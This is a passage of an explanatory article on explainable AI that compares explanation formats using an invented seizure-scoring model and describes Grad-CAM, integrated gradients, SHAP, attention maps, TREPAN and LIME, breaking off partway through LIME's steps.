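# The form of AI explanations: text, visuals, arguments and surrogate models, and whom each serves

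## The same prediction explained in four forms

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a given output. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) dates the field's beginnings to the 1980s and links its recent revival to machine-learning systems, such as deep neural networks, whose workings even experts struggle to follow. An explanation's format is the form in which it reaches the reader, such as a sentence, a picture, a set of arguments for and against, or a simpler model that imitates the original. Readers can learn different things from two formats, even when both start from the same calculation.

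### One patient, four explanations

A model small enough to check by hand shows how this happens. Imagine a program for people who have collapsed and briefly lost consciousness. It has three inputs, each equal to 1 if the sign was present and 0 if it was absent, and it computes

score = −1 + 4 × (tongue bite) + 1.5 × (confusion afterwards) − 2 × (pallor beforehand)

The model is invented and is not medical advice. If the score is above 0, the output is "seizure"; otherwise, it is "not a seizure". A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 0.5. The first patient had all three signs, so the score is −1 + 4 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.5, which gives a probability of about 0.92 and the output "seizure".

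The signs in the toy model at least point toward the right diagnosis. According to the clinical guide *Syncope in the Emergency Department*, a bite on the side of the tongue has a specificity of 96% for epilepsy, so it rarely occurs in other kinds of collapse. Its sensitivity is only 33%, so most seizures happen without it. The case report *Attacks With Urinary Incontinence Without Convulsions* notes that pallor suggests syncope, an ordinary faint. Doctors have real point scores for the same problem, and *A Rational Evaluation of the Syncope Patient* describes one with 94% sensitivity and specificity. The toy model's weights are harder to justify. Among 117 children, *Calgary score and modified calgary score in the differential diagnosis* found a cut tongue in 4 of 71 with syncope and 2 of 46 with epilepsy, so the sign did not help tell the two conditions apart in that group.

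Here is the patient's result as a bar chart of contributions:

```
                       lowers score | raises score
tongue bite                         |################  +4
confusion afterwards                |######            +1.5
pallor beforehand           ########|                  -2
```

A chart like this shows feature attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input pushed the output up or down. When the input is an image or text, designers often lay the scores over it as colours to make a heatmap.

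The same result as a written explanation: "Because the patient had a bitten tongue and was confused afterwards, this was most likely a seizure."

The argument-based explanation has two arguments that support "seizure", the tongue bite and the confusion, and one that attacks it, the pallor.

The same prediction can also be explained with a one-line rule, "If tongue bite, then seizure." This rule is a surrogate model, a simpler model that a reader consults in place of the original.

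All four explanations are accurate, but each leaves something out. The bars add up to 3.5, but the score is 2.5 because every patient starts at −1. A designer can easily leave this starting value off the chart, and without it readers couldn't work out that a patient with none of the signs still gets a seizure probability of 0.27.

The sentence omits the pallor, so the reader can't tell that anything counted against the output. The omission is realistic. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) wrote "because" sentences for real patients with the same diagnostic problem, using a template with room for two features, both in favour of the diagnosis. They chose two to keep the sentences easy to follow but not simplistic. Adding "despite the pallor" would fix the toy sentence and make it somewhat longer,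 but this fix wouldn't work with thirty inputs instead of three.

The arguments keep the pallor but lose the sizes. Suppose the weight on pallor were −5 instead of −2. The score would fall to −0.5 and the output would flip to "not a seizure", yet the same two supporting arguments and one attacking argument would stand on the page. (Some argumentation methods attach a numerical strength to each argument for this reason.)

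The rule uses only the tongue bite. It always matches the model for patients who have one, because their lowest possible score is 1. Read as a complete account of the model, however, it fails for a patient whose only sign is confusion. This is the only one of the eight combinations of signs on which the rule and the model differ. Showing two formats side by side can expose such a gap. *XALIGN* (2026) proposes doing this with real models, extracting rules and feature attributions from the same model and displaying them together so that analysts can look for agreements and contradictions. With the toy model, an analyst would notice that confusion has a bar in the chart but is missing from the rule.

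None of the four forms explains where the weights came from. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attribution can list the features behind a prediction and still hide that those features reflect inequalities in the training data.

### Sorting explanations by output format

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, reviewed more than 200 articles that proposed explanation methods. Earlier surveys had grouped methods by properties such as the stage at which they work or the kind of data they accept. Vilone and Longo added the format of what comes out, and distinguished five:

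| Format | What the reader gets | On the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Values, vectors or tables of numbers | +4, +1.5, −2 |
| Rules | IF-THEN statements, possibly with AND and OR | "If tongue bite, then seizure" |
| Textual | Statements in natural language | The "because" sentence |
| Visual | Heatmaps, graphs, plots | The bars |
| Mixed | A combination of the other four | The bars with their numbers printed beside them |

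The argument-based explanation has no row of its own. Vilone and Longo place arguments under rules, since an argument, like a rule, leads from premises to a conclusion, and an attack links arguments that conflict. Speith added two formats to the list, arguments and models. Arguments may suit a reader who wants to understand a decision, because people often reach decisions by weighing them. The case for adding models is that some methods produce a surrogate without turning it into numbers, text or a picture.

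The four forms overlap. Speith observes that arguments can appear visually, textually or even numerically. The toy's three arguments could be three lines of text, or three boxes with arrows running to a box marked "seizure". The rule could be a line of text or a decision tree with a single fork. The repaired sentence, "because of the tongue bite and the confusion, despite the pallor", is both a written explanation and an argument-based one. An explanation is argument-based if its parts are labelled "for" and "against", whatever the medium, and it is a surrogate if a reader can run it on a new patient and get an output.

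Other reviews classify explanations differently. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, report one scheme with visual, verbal and analytic explanations and another with textual, visual, numerical and mixed ones. A longer list in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) includes examples, meaning similar past cases, and counterfactuals, meaning nearly identical cases with a different output. A counterfactual for the toy patient would be "without the tongue bite, the output would have been 'not a seizure'", since the score would then be −1.5. A counterfactual is a kind of content and probably not a format, because one could write it, draw it or put it in a table.

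Much of the confusion comes from mixing up an explanation's format with the method that generates its content. The widely used method LIME fits a simple model around a single input to identify which features matter there. Speith compared five taxonomies and found LIME classified under surrogate models, simplification, feature importance and mixed formats. All of these labels are valid because they describe different aspects of the method. SHAP, another common method, divides an output among the input features, and Dhar and colleagues note that its values can become a bar chart, a table or a verbal summary. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) therefore records how a system generates an explanation separately from the format in which users see it.

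The separation matters when interpreting experiments. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), 30 participants saw a single patient's risk as raw rules, as a radar graph and as a list of contributing factors. All three displays drew on one model's output, although the graph and the list involved further processing. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), by contrast, a model had to classify an image and justify its own answer as free text, as a list of features, as IF-THEN rules or as formal logic. The model generated new content for each format, so two formats may differ in what they claim as well as in how they look.

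### The terms, applied to the toy

Anyone who can see the toy's formula can read off how it works. A post hoc explanation is for a model that was not built to be understood, and is usually produced after training and without changing the model. We can imitate this by sealing the formula in a box that accepts signs and returns a probability. An explainer program can still switch off one sign at a time and record what happens. Without the tongue bite the probability drops from 0.92 to 0.18, without the confusion it drops to 0.73, and without the pallor it rises to 0.99. These are valid attributions, but their order has changed, because pallor has the second-longest bar when effects are measured in score and the shortest when they are measured in probability. Both charts are correct, and a reader who doesn't check the units could come away with either impression.

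A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. The bar chart is local because it concerns one patient, and the formula is global. The wording of the one-line rule allows either reading. The rule is true as a local explanation, because the tongue bite was enough to produce this patient's output, but false as a global one, because the model does not sort everyone by tongue bites.

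Published work sometimes confuses scope with format. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025), a study with dairy farmers and software providers, took "textual", "rule-based", "global" and "local" from Vilone and Longo's classification and turned them into four formats. The local format was a chart of a single cow's measurements over time, and the global format was a comparison across the herd. A preference between those two could reflect the scope or the design of the display, and a comparison of many cows does not by itself explain how a model behaves.

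*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose a program explained the toy model's output with "because the patient's limbs were jerking". A doctor might find this convincing, but the model has no input for jerking limbs, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Now suppose a data error had given pallor a weight of +2. A faithful explanation would list pallor as evidence for a seizure. A neurologist would find that absurd, but the explanation would have revealed a real fault in the model.

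The same tension arises in the "because" sentences about real patients. Liedeker and colleagues filled their template with the two features that LIME ranked highest. When medical experts had not listed those features as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers substituted less important features that the experts had listed. The substitution makes the sentence more sensible to a physician, but it hides the cases in which the model relied on something a physician would question. That choice is defensible in a study of how doctors rate different types of explanation, but it would be a bad one in a tool meant to catch a model's errors.

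Jacovi and Goldberg regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who wrongly believes that an explanation shows how a model predicted reoffending. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They think it is more useful to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation loses information by simplifying, and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. The toy's "because" sentence illustrates this, since it gives two real reasons but omits another real consideration.

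Simulatability is how well someone who has seen explanations can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. For example, the model scores a new patient with only confusion at 0.5 and predicts "seizure", and scores another with confusion and pallor at −1.5 and predicts "not a seizure". A reader with the bar chart and the starting value can predict both outputs by adding up. A reader with only the "because" sentence and no medical knowledge will make the same prediction for both patients, and so get one wrong, because the sentence doesn't mention pallor. A reader with the three arguments reaches a tie on the second patient. The rule, the crudest of the four explanations, gives "not a seizure" for both patients, which is correct for the second but not for a good reason.

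*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the predictor sees an input and its explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, its output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the counterfactual version with and without the explanation for each question and measured the gain in accuracy. The predictor was a language model, so the results reflect the information in an explanation more than how people read it. Quoting the most influential sentence of the source text in a fixed template raised exact matches by 10 to 17 points across three models. When another language model rewrote the same evidence as a more fluent sentence, the gain was about 2 points. Hong and Roth conclude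 that information matters more than fluency. Both explanations started from the same evidence, so the rewriting most likely lost detail.

Papers disagree on whether simulatability is part of faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) allows that it can be seen as a special case, while *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* treats it as a measure of usefulness and contrasts it with faithfulness to the model's internals. The toy example supports keeping the two separate, because its one-line rule predicts most outputs correctly while ignoring two of the three inputs.

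Being able to predict a model's output is also different from knowing whether that output is right. In a bird-identification study, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counted a simulation as successful whenever the participant's answer matched the model's, even if the model had named the wrong bird. If the toy patient had actually fainted, a reader could correctly predict that the model would output "seizure" and still be misled. An explanation that improves simulatability need not reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong outputs) or improve trust calibration (accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones).

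### Who reads the explanation

Dhar and colleagues sort audiences by their goals into developers, validators such as auditors, operators such as doctors, and the subjects of decisions. It is worth separating lay users from professional ones, which makes five audiences, each with its own question about the toy:

- A developer wants to know whether the model works as intended, for instance whether the −2 for pallor reflects medicine or an accident of the data.
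- An auditor asks whether the model meets a standard of fairness, safety or law across all patients.
- A professional user, such as an emergency doctor, has to decide whether to act on this output for this patient within minutes.
- A lay user, perhaps a parent entering a child's signs into a phone app, asks what the output means and how far to believe it.
- The person affected, who might lose a driving licence over the word "seizure", asks why the output came out that way and what could change it.

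According to Dhar and colleagues, developers and auditors mostly need global explanations, while the people using or affected by a single decision need local ones. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality and accountability that regulators and auditors look for may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) lists developers, theorists, ethicists and users, but these groups can overlap. It describes a criminologist who belongs to three of them because she builds a predictive tool, uses it for research and worries about its effect on society. It also counts an insurer's staff, director and clients all as "users", although only the clients can be refused a policy. Dhar and colleagues find a similar problem in their own example, a hospital model that predicts readmission. Once the designers choose the clinician as the reader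 and a bar chart as the format, the patient receives no explanation.

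## How heatmaps and other visual explanations are computed

The bar chart for the toy seizure model needed only the weights in its formula, but an image classifier has no short formula. Even a small greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, and the same pixel may matter a great deal in one image and not at all in the next.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a simple way around this using gradients. A gradient measures how steeply an output changes when one input changes slightly. A program computes the gradient of the class score (such as the score for "dog") with respect to every pixel and shows the pixels with large gradients brightly. The resulting pictures are finely detailed but noisy, and they barely depend on the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that pixel-level pictures for the cat and the dog in one photograph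 look nearly identical. The paper's own method, Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, produces a less detailed picture that does depend on the class. *CLARiTy* (2025), a paper on locating disease in chest X-rays, calls this method the standard baseline for explaining such models.

### Grad-CAM, step by step

Grad-CAM is designed for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter slides across the image and records how strongly its pattern appears at each position. The resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map. Filters in late layers respond to larger things, such as parts of objects, and their maps are much smaller than the image. Selvaraju and colleagues normally use the last convolutional layer, because the layers after it discard information about position.

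1. Run the image through the network, choose a class, and take its raw score before the network converts it into a probability.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients within each map, which gives one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
5. Set every negative cell to zero.
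6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image as colours.

With y for the class score and A_k(i, j) for the value of feature map k in row i and column j, steps 3 to 5 are

weight_k = average over all cells of ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k weight_k × A_k(i, j))

Suppose a network has two 2-by-2 feature maps, with averaged gradients of +0.5 for map 1 and −0.3 for map 2. Map 1 therefore detects something that raises the score, and map 2 detects something that lowers it.

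| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.3 × map 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top right cell contains the strongest response in either map, and that response counts against the class. In the picture, the cell looks identical to the bottom right one, where neither filter responded. The bottom left cell is also misleading, though less obviously, because its faint 0.4 is 1.0 in favour minus 0.6 against.

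Selvaraju and colleagues cut the negative values because they wanted to show what supports the class and expected negative regions to belong to other objects. Without the cut, their maps also located objects less well. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) calls the cut a heuristic but agrees that it belongs after the addition. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that recovers the lost evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients. The weights here become −0.5 and +0.3, and only the top right cell is highlighted, at 1.5. The ordinary heatmap doesn't show whether this second one would highlight anything.

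*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identified a different problem, caused by the averaging in step 3. Suppose map 1's gradients are 0.2 in the top left and bottom right cells and 0.8 in the other two. Their average is still 0.5, but multiplying cell by cell gives the top left 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and the bottom left 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0. The bottom left contributed slightly more to the score, yet Grad-CAM shows the top left as five times as hot. Draelos and Carin propose HiResCAM, which skips the averaging. They prove that for a network ending in one fully connected layer, it highlights only locations that raised the class score. In their tests on photographs, Grad-CAM's regions were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's. The two methods agree when a network averages each feature map before a single final layer,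 because the gradient is then the same in every cell of a map. The standard ResNet-50, which is common in medical imaging, ends this way.

Even there, the heatmap can change while the model's output stays the same. Most classifiers convert their raw scores into probabilities with softmax, which depends only on the differences between the scores. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) examines how this affects heatmaps. In the 2-by-2 example, subtracting 0.6 from map 1's weight for every class lowers all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. But map 1's weight for the chosen class becomes −0.1, no cell is above zero, and the heatmap is blank.

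### Enlarging a 7-by-7 grid

*XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to children's chest X-rays with a ResNet-50. The network's final feature maps are 7 by 7, and the software enlarges the resulting heatmap to 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The enlargement is bilinear, meaning that each pixel gets a blend of the values of the nearest cells. *CBAM-Enhanced DenseNet121 for Multi-Class Chest X-Ray Classification with Grad-CAM Explainability* (2026) lays the heatmap's colours over the X-ray at 45% opacity so that the anatomy shows through.

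The blending produces smooth contours that look like an object's outline, but they contain only 49 numbers' worth of information. A small nodule could lie almost anywhere within a cell without changing the contours much. The pneumonia study divides its heatmaps into six lung zones (upper, middle and lower on each side), which is about as precise a reading as the grid can support.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, measured how poorly heatmaps can locate pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The regions that experts had marked averaged 709 pixels, less than one cell of a 7-by-7 grid. For each image, they selected the hottest pixels, matching the number in the expert's region, and counted the share that fell inside it. Across 11 models, Grad-CAM's share was between 0.9% and 2.4%.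 The marked regions covered 1.4% of the image on average, so pixels picked at random would have done about as well.

The coarse grid can't be the whole explanation, because methods that score individual pixels did hardly better on the same images, at 1.4% to 3.3%. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may have relied on cues outside the marked regions. If so, a heatmap that misses the pneumothorax could accurately show that the model reached its answer from other cues. Resolution still seems to be part of the problem, since *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind a human benchmark on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

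Grad-CAM was attractive because its heatmaps distinguish between classes. Taking the heatmap from an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps do this much less well as one moves to earlier layers.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Grad-CAM's scores have no fixed total, and standard practice is to rescale them to run from 0 to 1 before colouring. Bright red therefore marks the highest-scoring cell in that map, however weak the evidence was. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that gives each pixel, word or other input a signed score, with the scores adding up to a defined total.

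It also repairs a defect in plain gradients. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based explanation gives x no credit, even though x is the only reason the output isn't 0. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", and moves to the real input in a straight line, collecting gradients along the way. For input x, baseline b and model F, the score of feature i is

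IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b)) / ∂x_i dt

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the journey and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and x gets a score of 1, the full change in the output. This is an instance of completeness:

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(b)

In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the scores add up to the difference, and to use more steps if they don't.

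Completeness fixes the total only relative to the baseline, and the toy seizure model shows how much the choice of baseline matters. If the baseline is a patient with no signs, who scores −1, integrated gradients again gives +4 for the tongue bite, +1.5 for the confusion and −2 for the pallor. These sum to 3.5, the difference between the patient's score of 2.5 and the baseline's −1. If the baseline is instead a typical faint, in a patient who was pale but had neither a bitten tongue nor confusion, the baseline score is −3 and the total becomes 5.5. The tongue bite and confusion keep their values, but pallor gets zero because the patient and the baseline share it. Both charts are correct, but the first shows why this patient scored higher than someone with no signs, and the second shows why they scored higher than someone who fainted.

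For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline. The factor (x_i − b_i) then forces the score of every black pixel to zero, however the model used it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline is a poor choice for explaining a diagnosis of pneumothorax. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the all-zero baseline "often pathological" and list alternatives, including the average training image, a blurred copy of the input, and an average over many real images. They consider none of these neutral, because each defines absence differently. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreements are informative about the model only if the methods share their settings.

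### Shapley values and bar charts

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built SHAP on them, with features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. SHAP adds the features one at a time, credits each with the change it causes in the output, and averages that credit over every possible order to get the feature's final score.

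A new patient for the toy model has a bitten tongue and confusion but no pallor. The probability of a seizure is 0.27 with neither sign, 0.95 with the tongue bite alone, 0.62 with confusion alone and 0.99 with both.

| Order | Credit to tongue bite | Credit to confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tongue bite joins first | 0.95 − 0.27 = 0.68 | 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04 |
| Confusion joins first | 0.99 − 0.62 = 0.37 | 0.62 − 0.27 = 0.35 |
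| Average | 0.525 | 0.195 |

For n features the same average has the formula

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all the groups of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The values add up to the change in output, so a designer can stack them end to end as a bar chart that climbs from the starting value to the prediction:

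```
neither sign  ###########                               0.27
tongue bite              #####################          +0.525
confusion                                     ########  +0.195
output        ########################################  0.99
```

Confusion adds 0.35 if nothing else points to a seizure and almost nothing once the tongue bite is known. Its bar shows the average, 0.195, which describes neither case. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their method, integrated gradients, doesn't address such interactions between features either. Averaging over orders is also not the only fair way to split the credit. They give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Shapley values give each number half the credit, since the output stays at 0 until both have changed from the baseline. Integrated gradients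 gives all of it to the 1, because that is the smaller number all the way along the line from baseline to input. They write that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

SHAP usually starts from the average prediction over a set of data, so the bars depend on which patients are in that data. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's bar equals its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. If half of a hospital's patients are pale, the toy model's bar for pallor is −2 × (1 − 0.5) = −1 for a pale patient. A patient who is not pale gets a bar of +1 for a sign they don't have. At a hospital where 90% are pale, the pale patient's bar shrinks to −0.2, although the model and the patient are the same.

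Features that usually occur together cause another problem. If bitten tongues and confusion nearly always occurred together, removing one while keeping the other would test the model on patients who hardly exist. The alternative is to fill in the missing sign with whatever usually accompanies the known one, but that can confuse the features the model uses with those that merely occur alongside them. Sarpong and Commey report that experts have defended both approaches and that the literature contains at least four definitions of a model's Shapley value. They ask researchers to state which one they computed.

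The number of possible orders grows so fast with the number of features that software has to sample them. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features and 10,000 factorial orders. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values with a specially weighted regression, closely related to the one LIME uses.

### Highlighted words

A program can score the words of a text by any of these methods and colour the words instead of drawing bars. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a model that predicts the type of answer a question needs. Red words raised the predicted type's score, blue words lowered it and grey words were neutral. As expected, "how many" was evidence for a number, but the name "charles" was evidence for a yes-or-no answer, an accident of the training data that the colours made easy to spot.

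Large language models write free text, so there is no class score to divide among the parts of a prompt. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) creates a score by deleting parts of the prompt, asking the model for ten responses to each shortened version, and counting how many contain a chosen answer such as "no". It then uses these counts to estimate a Shapley value for each part and colours the part by that value.

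Someone has to choose which parts of the text to test. Testing single words is slow in a long text and breaks up phrases such as "made it worth it", whose meaning isn't in any one word. In an example by Boyle and colleagues, GPT-4o mini advises a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Colouring whole sentences picked out the right two, but didn't show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. When the user split the sentences into phrases, "signature and only dish" got a high score of its own. Four experts later compared explanations that people had segmented by hand with two automatic versions, and judged the hand-segmented ones most helpful 64% of the time. The group was very small, but the result fits the idea that how readable highlighting is depends largely on the choice of units.

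### Where, but not what or why

Heatmaps are good at showing which parts of an image influenced a classifier. When Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. This led them to check the training images, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the images, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82% to 90%. The heatmaps showed where the model was looking, but people had to suspect that it was using gender and count the images to support that suspicion.

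A heatmap marks a place but doesn't show which of its properties the model used. A warm patch over the lower left lung looks the same whether the model responded to cloudy tissue, the edge of the heart or a tube lying across the chest. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own example, where the map locates a cat but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" over other cats. They multiplied the map by a sharper pixel-level one made with guided backpropagation, which brought out the stripes and pointed ears. However, guided backpropagation does badly on tests that scramble a model's weights to see whether the picture changes. Signed scores help somewhat. On a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina, integrated gradients gave positive scores to the edges of lesions and negative scores to their interiors, which suggests that the network was using the boundaries.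 The scores don't explain why a boundary should indicate more severe disease, which is a medical question.

A heatmap for a class also doesn't show how much probability the model assigns to that class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for people to notice, until the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". It gave "boxer" and "tiger cat" probabilities of practically zero, yet the Grad-CAM maps for those classes still highlighted the correct animals. The researchers present this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that a sensible-looking map for a diagnosis may come from a model that gives the diagnosis almost no probability.

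### Attention maps

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, split text into small units called tokens. At each layer, the network updates every token by mixing in information from others. The attention weights are the proportions of that mix. They are easy to draw as a heatmap because they are never negative, sum to 1, and are already computed by the network, but the heatmap is not necessarily an explanation.

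Sarpong and Commey summarise the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Critics showed that very different attention weights can produce the same or nearly the same output, so one attention pattern can't be singled out as the reason for that output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only one, and proposed testing whether a given pattern is plausible for the model. Their reply has some force, since Shapley values and integrated gradients also differ in how they divide credit for the same output, and few people would discard both for that reason.

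The objection that attention weights are incomplete explanations is harder to answer. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that in an older kind of network, a word can influence the output through the network's memory as well as through attention. Information in a transformer also travels by routes other than attention. And an attention weight measures how much of a token went into the mix, but doesn't indicate whether the token pushed the output up or down.

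Later methods try to fill in what is missing. Attention rollout traces influence back to the input by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers, allowing for the part of each token that passes through unchanged. Another method passes the class score backwards through the attention layers and the layers between them, keeping the total constant at each step. *CLARiTy* cites a comparison on images other than chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM was more faithful than attention rollout.

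## How surrogate models stand in for a complex model

A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, fitted to a complex model's outputs on many inputs. In medicine, a reader can run a surrogate on the next patient, which they can't do with a heatmap. The fitting doesn't use the correct answers, so a surrogate that closely matches a flawed diagnostic model repeats its misdiagnoses.

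### Growing a tree from a network's outputs

Craven and Shavlik's 1995 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a method for turning a trained neural network into a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions that ends in a classification. Ordinary tree-growing programs learn from a fixed set of examples. Each question divides those examples among its branches, so the lower parts of the tree have few left to learn from. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new cases and using the network to classify them.

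1. Run the training examples through the network and replace their labels with its outputs.
2. Pick the branch with the most to gain, meaning the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree.
3. Invent cases that satisfy every condition on the way to that branch, until there are at least 1,000 to work with, and let the network classify them.
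4. Choose the question that best separates the network's classes. It may take the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?"
5. Stop splitting a branch when nearly all its cases get the same class, and stop altogether at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

A tree of this kind can reproduce the toy seizure model's outputs with two questions. The first is whether the patient bit their tongue, and a yes leads to "seizure". The second, for everyone else, is whether the patient had both confusion and no pallor.

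In step 3, TREPAN draws a random value for each feature separately, so some of the invented cases may combine values that real patients rarely have, a weakness it shares with Shapley values.

Craven and Shavlik compared the extracted trees with trees that a standard program, C4.5, built directly from the data. They measured fidelity as the percentage of unseen test cases on which the extracted tree and the network agreed.

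| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller: for protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 questions on average and C4.5's had 155. Craven and Shavlik call the extracted trees close approximations of the networks, which seems generous for promoters. On that task, the tree's prediction differed from the network's in one case in seven, and it matched the correct answer more often than it matched the network's prediction.

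Much current extraction starts from tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees and do very well on tabular data. Each path through a tree is a readable rule, but an ensemble has far too many of them. For example, 500 trees that are each six questions deep contain 32,000 rules (*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, 2025). Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, review ways to reduce the rules to a readable number, including linear models that select a few rules, genetic algorithms that search for a single tree, and methods that sample extra training points. They note that none of these guarantees the same outputs as the ensemble.

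### Seven patients out of eight

The toy model is small enough to count the fidelity of the one-line rule, "If tongue bite, then seizure", over every possible patient.

| Tongue bite | Confusion | Pallor | Score | Model | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2.5 | seizure | seizure |
| yes | yes | no | 4.5 | seizure | seizure |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | seizure | seizure |
| yes | no | no | 3 | seizure | seizure |
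| no | yes | yes | −1.5 | not a seizure | not a seizure |
| **no** | **yes** | **no** | **0.5** | **seizure** | **not a seizure** |
| no | no | yes | −3 | not a seizure | not a seizure |
| no | no | no | −1 | not a seizure | not a seizure |

The rule matches the model in seven of eight cases, failing only for the patient with confusion alone. This fidelity of 87.5% is within the range that TREPAN achieved, and a developer might reasonably accept it. But the rule is wrong for this patient, because it gives the opposite output and omits confusion, the only sign that led to the model's actual output.

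The 87.5% is also calculated as if all eight kinds of patient were equally common. The same rule would have a fidelity of 60% at a hospital where 40% of patients have confusion and nothing else, and 100% at a hospital that never sees such patients. A fidelity figure means little without a description of the cases used to calculate it.

### A straight line around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a method that imitates a complex model only near the input that someone wants explained.

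1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make altered copies by removing parts at random, and run each copy through the model.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the model's outputs.

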